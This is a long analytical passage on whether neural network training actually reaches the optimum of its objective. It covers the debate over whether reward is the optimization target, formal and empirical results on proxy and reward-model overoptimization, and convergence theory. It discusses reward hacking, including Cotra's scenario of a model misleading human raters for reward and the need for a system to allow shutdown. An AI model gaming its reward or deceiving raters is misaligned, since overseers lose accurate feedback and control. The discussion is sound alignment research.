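Turner accepted that the essay, taken alone, might leave a reader wondering how SGD trains anything. He later removed the general claim that reward reinforces computations already present, and wrote instead that it makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. But he thought the GPT-3 comparison missed a difference between supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the data supply the right answer and the gradient points directly toward it, while a reinforcement learning agent learns only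 from what it did.

A short calculation shows how large this difference can be. Suppose one parameter θ sets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) of some output. If the output is the correct next word and the loss is the usual −log p, training raises θ in proportion to 1 − p. If the output is instead an action that earns Δ more reward than the alternative, policy-gradient training raises θ, on average, in proportion to Δp(1 − p). When p is one in a million, the first quantity is almost 1 and the second is about a millionth of Δ. So supervised training strongly corrects a model that almost never predicts the right word, while policy-gradient training barely changes the probability of an action that the agent almost never takes.

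This supports Turner's point about the trash robot, which might never touch the button. It is a much weaker objection to Christiano's main argument, because some of a model's ordinary answers are already more confident than others, so it can learn that raters like confident answers without stumbling on anything rare. Christiano argued in his comment that no exploration was needed.

Turner also replied that Christiano's argument isn't "mechanistic", meaning that it gives a reason why something should happen, possibly a good one, without tracing what would cause it. He is right that a lower loss somewhere else can't cause anything by itself. In the earlier example with two valleys, the run that ended in the worse valley would have taken the same steps even if the other valley had been a thousand times deeper, as long as the curve along the run's path stayed the same. To conclude from "A has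 lower loss" that "training will learn A", one also has to believe that small improvements lead from the current network to A.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the forum, tried to supply such a path. He imagined an agent that receives its reward as one of its inputs. If it is curious, it may notice that the reward rises and falls with its own behavior, and eventually consider whether raising it would be a good idea. Even if it answers no, training could make "yes" slightly more likely, because "yes" would lead to more reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had inspired the essay, objected that the training algorithm doesn't look ahead, so no gradient would make "yes" more likely if the agent never tries it. Matthew Gray, another commenter, asked what would happen if the network already contained a parameter for how strongly it pursues reward. He thought training would obviously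 increase it. Turner answered that this assumed the point in dispute, since a newly initialized network probably has no such parameter.

Large language models weaken that answer, because engineers start reinforcement learning with a network already trained on a vast amount of text, much of it about people pursuing rewards, grades and approval. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that in 2022 he hadn't understood that such pretraining would make thoughts about reward available early in reinforcement learning. He added that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts, but that whether it does is an empirical question.

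### The weak charge and the strong charge

Critics of argmax reasoning can mean either of two things, and they need very different evidence for each.

The weak form is that nothing guarantees that training reaches the optimum. A single example, such as the two valleys, is enough to establish it. Turner gave a more realistic example in a later exchange with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. A network trained on the outputs of a larger network often reaches a substantially lower loss than the same network trained from scratch on the original data until it stops improving. Better weights therefore existed that ordinary training did not find. Christiano accepts the weak form. It refutes any claim to have proved that training will produce the worst policy an objective allows, but it hardly affects a forecast like Cotra's, which is not a proof.

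The strong form of the charge is that asking what would score best leads to worse predictions than reasoning some other way. In his exchange with Hubinger, Turner criticized a habit in which someone describes an algorithm in English, thinks of another that would get lower loss, and concludes that SGD will favor the second. He said that loss doesn't constrain training nearly that tightly. Hubinger replied that SGD selects for some combination of low loss and the training method's own biases, and that one can learn something by holding either fixed and asking what the other favors. Turner denied that anyone knows enough about this to support the conclusions people draw from it.

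Turner still finds it useful to ask what training selects for, so he doesn't hold the most extreme version of the strong form. He wants people to use the answers as a list of possible failures and then check whether training could plausibly produce each one.

Cotra has described the kind of evidence that would persuade her. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognizing red. They would then choose a training procedure that should reward using it, such as rewarding the model for approaching red objects. Before training, they would predict that the model will instead learn a specific different behavior, such as approaching purple objects, because gradient descent more naturally produces it. Finally, they would train the model and show that their prediction was right. Cotra would want many such results across different domains, and she expects most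 people, including optimists, to think they would be very hard to produce. She would learn little from one success, since she thought the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and awareness of their situation that her argument depends on.

This is a reasonable test of the search objection, because anyone who says that gradient descent predictably misses high scores should be able to predict some of the misses. But it is too narrow to test the strong form as a whole. The agent in the maze collected its yellow gems as training required, and a prediction about its goal could still fail. Critics can also show that argmax predictions are often wrong without knowing how training will go wrong. A fairer test would compare two forecasters predicting the trained system's behavior in new situations, one who sees only the objective and one who also sees the starting network and the training data.

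*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a failure that suggests how this might happen. The reward has one part for a correct answer and another for using the required format. If the problems are too hard for the model, it soon earns nearly all the format reward, while its accuracy stays near zero. Someone who asked only what would score best would have predicted correct answers in the right format. Christiano's rule predicts the result better if one applies it to changes the model can easily make, because even a wrong answer scores higher in the right format.

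Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar limit in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He expects trained agents to come close to maximizing reward in situations they easily reach during training. His example of a situation they don't reach is a world where the Bitcoin blockchain is 20 million blocks long. At the time, it had about 750,000 blocks. An agent might never have received any reward in such a world, so its behavior there would not affect its training score.

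## Whether a flawed objective fails only at its maximum

Training is not guaranteed to reach the exact maximum of its objective. Critics could use this fact to answer many risk arguments if a flawed objective did harm only at that maximum. But if the harm starts earlier, a search that scores well without reaching the maximum can cause it.

### Why a proxy squeezes out what it omits

Suppose a school board pays its principal only for math scores. The principal gains by replacing an hour of music with an hour of math whenever this raises scores, however slightly. If it always does, the timetable that maximizes scores has no music.

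Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's true utility U rises with each of them. They represent limited resources as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state s. C also rises with every attribute, so raising one eventually requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

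Their first theorem says that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. The proof is that otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been the maximum.

The second theorem identifies when having some attributes at their floors can make the world bad. Suppose that for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact. Here, that means pushing any attribute far enough in either direction either violates the resource constraint or brings utility below u. Then for any u, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, there is some floor low enough that optimization eventually leaves the person with utility u or less. The converse also holds.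 Since u can be any number, the possible loss has no limit. Diminishing returns are one typical reason the condition holds, because trades that were worthwhile at first stop being so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, maximizing it sets those two to about 7.07 each and the other two to 0, so true utility is about 14.1. In the simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose for a while and then fell. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

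The theorem applies however the robot searches, but it assumes that the search succeeds in the limit, and critics of argmax reasoning reject that assumption.

### Tracing one example

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Two things matter, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty, and true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy is x alone. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64.

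Start from (3, 3), which is worth 6. The proxy's maximum is at about (4.25, 0), which is worth only 4.25. Neth gives these endpoints, and the route between them depends on how the search moves. Suppose it leaves y alone until the resources run out, then gives up only as much y as it must. Some points on the way are:

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
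| 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.10 | 1.51 | 5.61 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The state (3, 3) uses only 16 of the 20 units, so x can at first rise without lowering y. True value starts to fall at x = 3.58, when the proxy has made less than half of its possible gain. At x = 4, with 80% of the gain made, true value is back at its starting level, and further optimization takes it below that level. The tradeoff also gets steeper, with y falling 1.5 times as fast as x rises when the decline begins, 4 times as fast at x = 4, and 19 times as fast at the end.

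Starting from (2, 2), where true value is 4, the same procedure first raises x to 4 and leaves y unchanged, which brings true value to 6. True value then falls to 4.25, as the bottom rows of the table show. A comparison of only the first and last states would show a gain of 0.25 and miss the fall from 6.

A careless search could do damage much sooner. Moving from (3, 3) to (3.1, 0) raises the proxy and cuts true value almost in half, and the proxy includes no penalty for the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot may waste omitted attributes like this, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. They get a better result for an "efficient" robot, which reduces omitted attributes only when doing so allows a gain in the proxy. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, every gain in the proxy within some neighborhood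 of the starting state is also a gain in true utility. A person who keeps replacing the proxy before the robot leaves that neighborhood can go on improving the world for some time.

### What the theorem leaves open

Neth thinks the theorem is weaker than it looks. It describes the limit of optimization but gives no rate, so the harm could come after a week or after a million years. The theorem also depends on the floors. In the example, the person who started at (2, 2) comes out ahead because y stops at zero. If y could fall to −10, the proxy's maximum would be at about (4.32, −10), which is worth −5.68.

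He also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He instead proposes Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Given the first theorem, maximizing the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), since no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, and fails at (2, 2).

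Actual Balance is easier to believe than compactness, but it too concerns only the end of the process. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means optimizing a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires people to notice the turning point, which may be hard if the effects are delayed or if they used a proxy because they couldn't measure true value. With an AI system, it also requires that the system let people switch it off.

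### Measuring the turning point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where the decline begins for language models. Companies often train these models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking the results with real people throughout would have been expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

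They optimized with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights. It takes an exact argmax, but only over n answers that the model could already give.

To measure how hard each method pushed, they used the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n one can calculate it exactly. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. The winner of n draws lands near rank u with n·u^(n−1) times the usual probability, and averaging the logarithm of that gives

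KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Optimization pressure grows very slowly with the number of samples. Picking the better of two answers uses about 0.19 nats, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. With n samples, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before. Taylor's quantilizer provides the same kind of cap.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

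best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original model. The constant α describes how much optimization helps at first, β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks, and both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 1,000, the curve would return to zero at about 24 nats, which would require about 50 billion samples per question. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

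The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger language model didn't make it worse, since gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect, so the researchers warn against using KL to compare methods.

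The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which matters for the dispute over argmax reasoning because it means neither method had reached the proxy's maximum when the harm began.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length even when it no longer helps.

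Their setup leaves out the gap between what human judges choose and what people really want. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Later measurements

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not mean much, but the score still rose and then fell as d increased.

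Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the turning point depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192.

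They also proved a ceiling in a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to determine which answers are better. With p = 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises that threshold only from about 7 nats to about 13.

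In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to M. Growth proportional to log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy are stronger evidence of slow growth than of the square root specifically. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, and left tests with human judges and actual policy training to future work.

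### When mild optimization stays safe

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They drew true and proxy rewards at random, varied how closely the two agreed, and optimized the proxy with increasing strength. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest they found no such drop, even under the strongest optimization. Engineers don't choose rewards at random, so the percentage may not carry over to real systems, but the experiments show that a flawed objective can be harmless even at its maximum.

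They explain this geometrically, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which that reward rises steadily. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, a search that follows the proxy raises both rewards at first. When the search reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

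A small error in the proxy can determine where the search ends up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy slightly rewards an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step toward the real one. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the intermediate goal, because going on to the real goal would commit the agent to a very long wait elsewhere.

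The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the proxy's direction is at most θ degrees from the true one, a step is certain to help as long as its own angle to the proxy's direction is below 90 − θ. So the search should stop once the ratio of a step's proxy gain to that of an equally long step straight in the proxy's direction falls below sin θ. In Neth's example, θ is 45 degrees, so the cutoff is about 0.71. From (3, 3), the ratio is 1 while x rises with y unchanged, and it drops to 0.55 once raising x lowers y. The rule stops the search at (3.58, 3), exactly where true value begins to fall.

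In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as reward might fall under any reward function within θ. If people underestimate θ, the protection can fail completely.

Engineers who train models on human feedback usually rely on a different safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the new model close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty may not be enough. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of it exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

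For example, suppose the error X exceeds t with probability 1/t². The chance of an error above a million is then one in a trillion. A policy that raises this chance to one in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.00016 nats, less than a thousandth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

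Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for policies whose proxy reward is arbitrarily high while their utility is no better than the original model's. The definition is milder than the name suggests, because it requires only that the benefit of training disappear. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A policy-gradient method would have great difficulty discovering an output with a probability of one in a trillion, so the local nature of its search may protect people in this case.

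They prove the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Under those assumptions, it is better for the optimizer to get as close to the maximum as it can. They tested two open-source reward models, which seemed to have light tails, though one test was ambiguous. But they think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured also suggest that proxy errors are worse than independent noise.

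### How close to the maximum an argument has to get

In the version of Neth's example in which y can fall to −10, a search needs very little precision to cause an ordinary loss but much more to cause an extreme one. The highest possible x is then about 4.32. A search that stops 1% short of this leaves a true value of about 3.5, already well below the initial 6. Lowering the true value to −5.68 takes far more precision, because the search must halve the remaining distance between x and its maximum for each further unit it takes from y. The unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would therefore require unlimited precision here.

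With other trade-offs, the damage starts earlier. If each unit of x gained meant losing ten units of y from the beginning, a search that got halfway would do half the total damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) lists several proposals for limiting optimization power to protect against flawed objectives, including quantilizers and the stopping rule above. How much such limits help depends on when the damage occurs during the search, which we can't tell from a proxy's score alone.

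Most risk arguments therefore require only that optimization pass some threshold, not that it reach the global optimum. Arbital's flooded workshop and Bostrom's AI that endlessly recounts its paperclips are exceptions. To answer an argument like Cotra's, a critic would have to show that training stops before the point where misleading the raters earns more reward than honest work, not just before the global optimum.

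## How low gradient descent drives the training loss

Gradient descent often brings a network's training loss to zero, the lowest value a squared error can take. This happens even with arbitrary labels, as Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. These networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. One type of image classifier has about 100 parameters for every training example. Gradient descent follows only the local slope, yet it finds a global minimum in these cases, so the slope must be a better guide than the example with two valleys suggests.

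### A slope that vanishes only at zero loss

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Let A be the table of training inputs, with one row for each of n examples, y the list of target outputs, and w the list of weights. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½‖Aw − y‖²

Write r for the list of errors, Aw − y. The gradient of the loss is Aᵀr, so

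‖∇L‖² = rᵀ(AAᵀ)r ≥ μ‖r‖² = 2μL

AAᵀ is an n-by-n matrix of dot products between training inputs. Its smallest eigenvalue, μ, is the smallest value that rᵀ(AAᵀ)r can take when r has length 1.

Now imagine infinitely small steps, so that the weights move continuously with velocity −∇L. Mathematicians call this gradient flow. The loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μL

and therefore

L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2μt)

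If μ is positive, the loss falls to zero exponentially. The gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero, so there is no local minimum or saddle point where gradient descent could stop early.

The value of μ depends on how distinct the training inputs are. Take two inputs of length 1 whose dot product is 0.6. The smallest eigenvalue of their table is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so by time 5 the loss is at most e^(−4), or about 2%, of its initial value. If the inputs are nearly identical, with a dot product of 0.99, μ is 0.01 and the bound doesn't reach 2% until time 200. If they are identical, μ is zero, and no weights can fit both examples when their targets differ. μ is also zero whenever there are more examples than weights, because the rows of A can't all be independent. The proof uses overparameterization to rule out this case.

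Real training takes steps of finite size, but with a small enough learning rate η, the same reasoning shows that the loss after t steps is at most (1 − ημ)ᵗ times its initial value. SGD normally converges more slowly, because random sampling keeps disturbing the weights even near the minimum. But when some setting of the weights fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero there, so the disturbance shrinks along with the errors. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) gives this as the reason SGD can also converge exponentially.

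### Curved valleys

The derivation used only the inequality between the gradient and the loss, a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It did not use the convexity of the linear model's loss, though convexity would also lead us to expect gradient descent to work. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) builds a general theory on this condition.

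The earlier network with two weights, whose loss is (vw − 1)², is a small example. The minima of a convex function never form a bent curve like vw = 1, so this loss isn't convex even in a tiny region around a minimum. Liu and colleagues show that this is typical of overparameterized networks, and *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that convexity can't be the basis for analyzing them. Still, the squared gradient of (vw − 1)² is 4(v² + w²) times the loss, so the condition fails only near (0, 0). Gradient flow also keeps v² − w² constant, so from a start at (2, 0), v² + w² never falls below 4, and the loss is at most e^(−16t). But from (1, −1), the flow runs straight into the saddle point at (0, 0) and stops with a loss of 1. A randomly chosen start has essentially no chance of lying on the line that leads there.

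The condition needs to hold only in the region that training passes through. Liu and colleagues prove that if it holds throughout a large enough ball around the starting weights, the ball contains a global minimum and gradient descent converges to one without leaving the ball.

The loss can approach zero without the weights settling at a minimum. *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent* (2023) includes an example with one parameter θ and cost θ²/(2(1 + θ²)²). Gradient flow from any θ between −1 and 1 leads to the minimum at zero. From θ = 2, the parameter grows forever, and the cost approaches zero without reaching it. Gradient flow fails to find the minimizing weights here, but it still lowers the loss. A critic of argmax reasoning would need a case where it fails to lower the loss.

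### Why width helps

A neural network's output is close to a linear function of its weights when the weights change only slightly. Each training example has a gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights, which in a linear model is just the input. The table of dot products between these gradients is the network's tangent kernel, and it replaces AAᵀ in the derivation above. The loss falls exponentially as long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive μ, but this is hard to guarantee because the kernel changes as the weights change.

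Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that this difficulty disappears in infinitely wide networks. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve and let the number of neurons in each hidden layer grow without limit. The kernel then approaches a fixed table and stays there during training, because a wide network has so many weights that each one needs to move only slightly to change the output a lot. Training on squared error therefore follows the same kind of equation as in a linear model. Their theorem covers training for any fixed length of time, so Du, Lee and colleagues deny that it establishes convergence to a global minimum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say it does for infinite width.

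Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved convergence for networks of finite width with one hidden layer. Their proof assumes random initial weights, enough neurons, and no two parallel training inputs. In rough outline, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue starts safely above zero. While it stays there, the loss falls exponentially, so the steps shrink fast enough to limit their total length. In a wide network, moving the weights such a short distance can't change the kernel much, so the eigenvalue stays above zero and the loss keeps falling.

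Proofs for deeper networks followed within weeks, but they require extremely wide layers. The proof by Du, Lee and colleagues requires each layer's width to grow with the fourth power of the number of training examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. With 1,000 examples, the fourth power alone is a trillion neurons per layer. The required width also grows exponentially with the number of layers in ordinary networks, but not in residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input. The proof covers gradient descent on squared error with smooth activation functions, but not SGD.

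Allen-Zhu and colleagues do cover SGD, as well as the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their proof requires a network whose width is polynomial in the numbers of examples and layers and in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. According to Du, Lee and colleagues, this polynomial includes the number of examples raised to the 30th power. For 1,000 examples, that factor is 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomials are "quite large" and say that most of the size comes from a worst-case treatment of ReLU.

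A later result is much closer to real networks. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) prove that gradient descent can reach a global minimum when the total number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of examples. They also prove that this rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

In many of these proofs, the weights stay close to their random starting values, but in practice they often move further. To test whether these results still hold there, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and plotted the loss around the current weights at six stages of training. The gradient remained large enough, and moving against it lowered the loss. Sutherland's lecture notes describe another mismatch with theory. In experiments with a fixed learning rate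 η, the fastest rate at which the slope changes tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near that value. Each step is certain to lower the loss only while this rate is below 2/η.

So the theorems explain how a local method can reach a global minimum, but not fully why real networks do. The better evidence that real networks reach one is that engineers regularly see the training loss go to zero.

### Traps and hard problems

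The loss surfaces of neural networks contain bad local minima. The earlier network with a single ReLU weight gets stuck at a loss of 1 whenever its weight starts negative. If the network instead sums 20 such units, each with its own weight, gradient flow gets stuck only when all 20 weights start negative. When each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, this happens in about one in a million runs.

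Safran and Shamir (2018), in *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a harder case, in which they trained a small network to imitate another network of the same size, so a perfect solution existed. For networks with 6 to 20 hidden neurons, they proved that local minima with a loss above zero also exist, and in their experiments gradient descent often ended in one. Adding a few neurons to the trained network made this much rarer. Sutherland reports that Ding, Li and Sun later proved that bad local minima can appear with almost any activation function. Both results refute the claim that neural networks have no bad local minima, but they don't contradict the convergence theorems, which concern wide networks near a random start and allow bad minima elsewhere.

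Saddle points are a separate problem. Gradient descent almost surely avoids ending at one, but Sutherland notes that it can take exponentially long to get away, in which case a real training run would end while still near the saddle point.

Some training problems are hard for every known method. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention a proof by Blum and Rivest that training a neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof uses a network of only three neurons. It concerns the worst possible dataset for a network of fixed size, and the problem is easier for an engineer who can add neurons.

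Parities are harder to dismiss, because another method solves them easily. Suppose each input is a string of d random bits, and the label h depends on a secret subset of the positions. The label is +1 if an even number of the bits in those positions are 1, and −1 otherwise. Let g be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one of its weights. If the loss is half the squared error, the only part of the average gradient for that weight that depends on the secret subset is −E[h·g].

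There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the labels for any two of them are uncorrelated, so the squares of E[h·g] over all subsets add up to exactly E[g²]. For a typical subset, the square is only about E[g²]/2ᵈ. With 30 bits, the useful part of the gradient is about 1/33,000 of the typical size of g. With 100 bits, it is less than a quadrillionth, far too small to detect among the random errors of SGD. Yet Gaussian elimination modulo 2 recovers the secret subset from slightly more than d examples.

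A wide enough network can still reach zero training loss on a fixed list of these strings, because the convergence theorems allow arbitrary labels. It would memorize the list and do no better than chance on new strings. Parities therefore show that gradient descent can fit a fixed training set and still miss a rule that would bring the loss on new data to zero. This matters most when training keeps supplying new data.

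### The floor in language model pretraining

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, does supply new data, because engineers usually go through most of the text only about once. The training loss is therefore roughly the same as the loss on new text. This loss is again −log p, where p is the network's probability for the correct next token, a word or part of a word.

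This loss can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If a story reports the roll of a fair die, a model does best by giving each number a probability of one in six, for an average loss of log 6, or about 1.79 nats. Other tokens, such as the second half of a familiar name, are almost certain.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the floor from a large set of training runs. They fitted the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, with the formula

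L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 nats, compared with a floor of 1.69. In the formula, about 0.08 of the 0.25-nat difference comes from the limited size of the network and 0.16 from the limited amount of text. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token, and the floor corresponds to about 18%.

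Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every parameter, so it wasn't overparameterized. By a rough count, no training method could have brought its loss to zero, even on the text it had already seen. If the floor measures the unpredictability of text, 1.4 trillion tokens contain about 3.4 trillion bits that nobody could predict. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters hold only about 1.1 trillion bits. The network was too small to memorize all its training data, so its failure to reach zero loss isn't evidence against SGD.

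The fit does not show that SGD found the best available weights, though. The 1.69 is an extrapolation from networks trained with ordinary gradient methods. If those methods always fell short by some fixed amount, the fit would count that amount as part of the floor. The last term is similarly ambiguous, because in a single pass less text also means fewer training steps. Turner observes that a network can reach a lower loss by learning from a larger network's outputs, which suggests that ordinary training does not reach the lowest loss the network could achieve.

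The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the DeepMind data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) and estimated the floor at about 1.82 nats, 0.13 nats above the original estimate. That difference is half of Chinchilla's original distance from the floor. Neither fit can show how much of the remaining distance a better search would remove.

Liu and colleagues suggest how the theory might apply to models like these. They weaken their condition so that it must hold only while the loss is above some threshold, and prove that gradient descent then gets below the threshold quickly. For a language model, the threshold would have to lie above the floor. They conjecture that many large systems behave as if they were overparameterized until engineers stop training. If they are right, local search does little harm until late in training. The theorem doesn't cover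 what happens below the threshold.

### Repeated data and fine-tuning

Engineers can lower the training loss further by repeating the text, if the network is large enough to memorize it. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which studied training with plentiful computing power and scarce text, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that adding more passes and more parameters eventually made the loss on new text worse. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, improved the results. Like early stopping, strong weight decay gives up the lowest training loss for better predictions on new text.

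Fine-tuning, in which engineers train a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, is closer to the conditions of the convergence theorems. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers to imitate. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than ten million per prompt. The loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass over the data, but OpenAI made 16 passes because people preferred the answers of models trained for longer. With this many parameters and passes, the training loss could realistically get close to zero, provided that identical prompts don't come with different answers.

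Critics therefore can't rely on the claim that SGD stops far above the global minimum in supervised training of an overparameterized network on a fixed set of examples. Someone who assumes that training reaches the optimum will correctly predict that the network, if trained for long enough, reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Its behavior on other inputs depends on which of the many zero-loss solutions SGD finds.

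The critics have a stronger case in single-pass pretraining, where nobody has shown that the final weights are the best possible. But most of Chinchilla's estimated loss was loss that no model could remove, and the rest came at least partly from its limited size and data, so a large loss alone is weak evidence of a poor search. The convergence theorems also assume a fixed set of training examples with known targets, which an agent that learns from reward doesn't have.

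## Which zero-loss solution gradient descent picks

When many settings of a network's weights have zero training loss, the objective doesn't distinguish between them. The one that training reaches depends on the starting weights, the step size and the update rule. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others its implicit bias.

### One example and two weights

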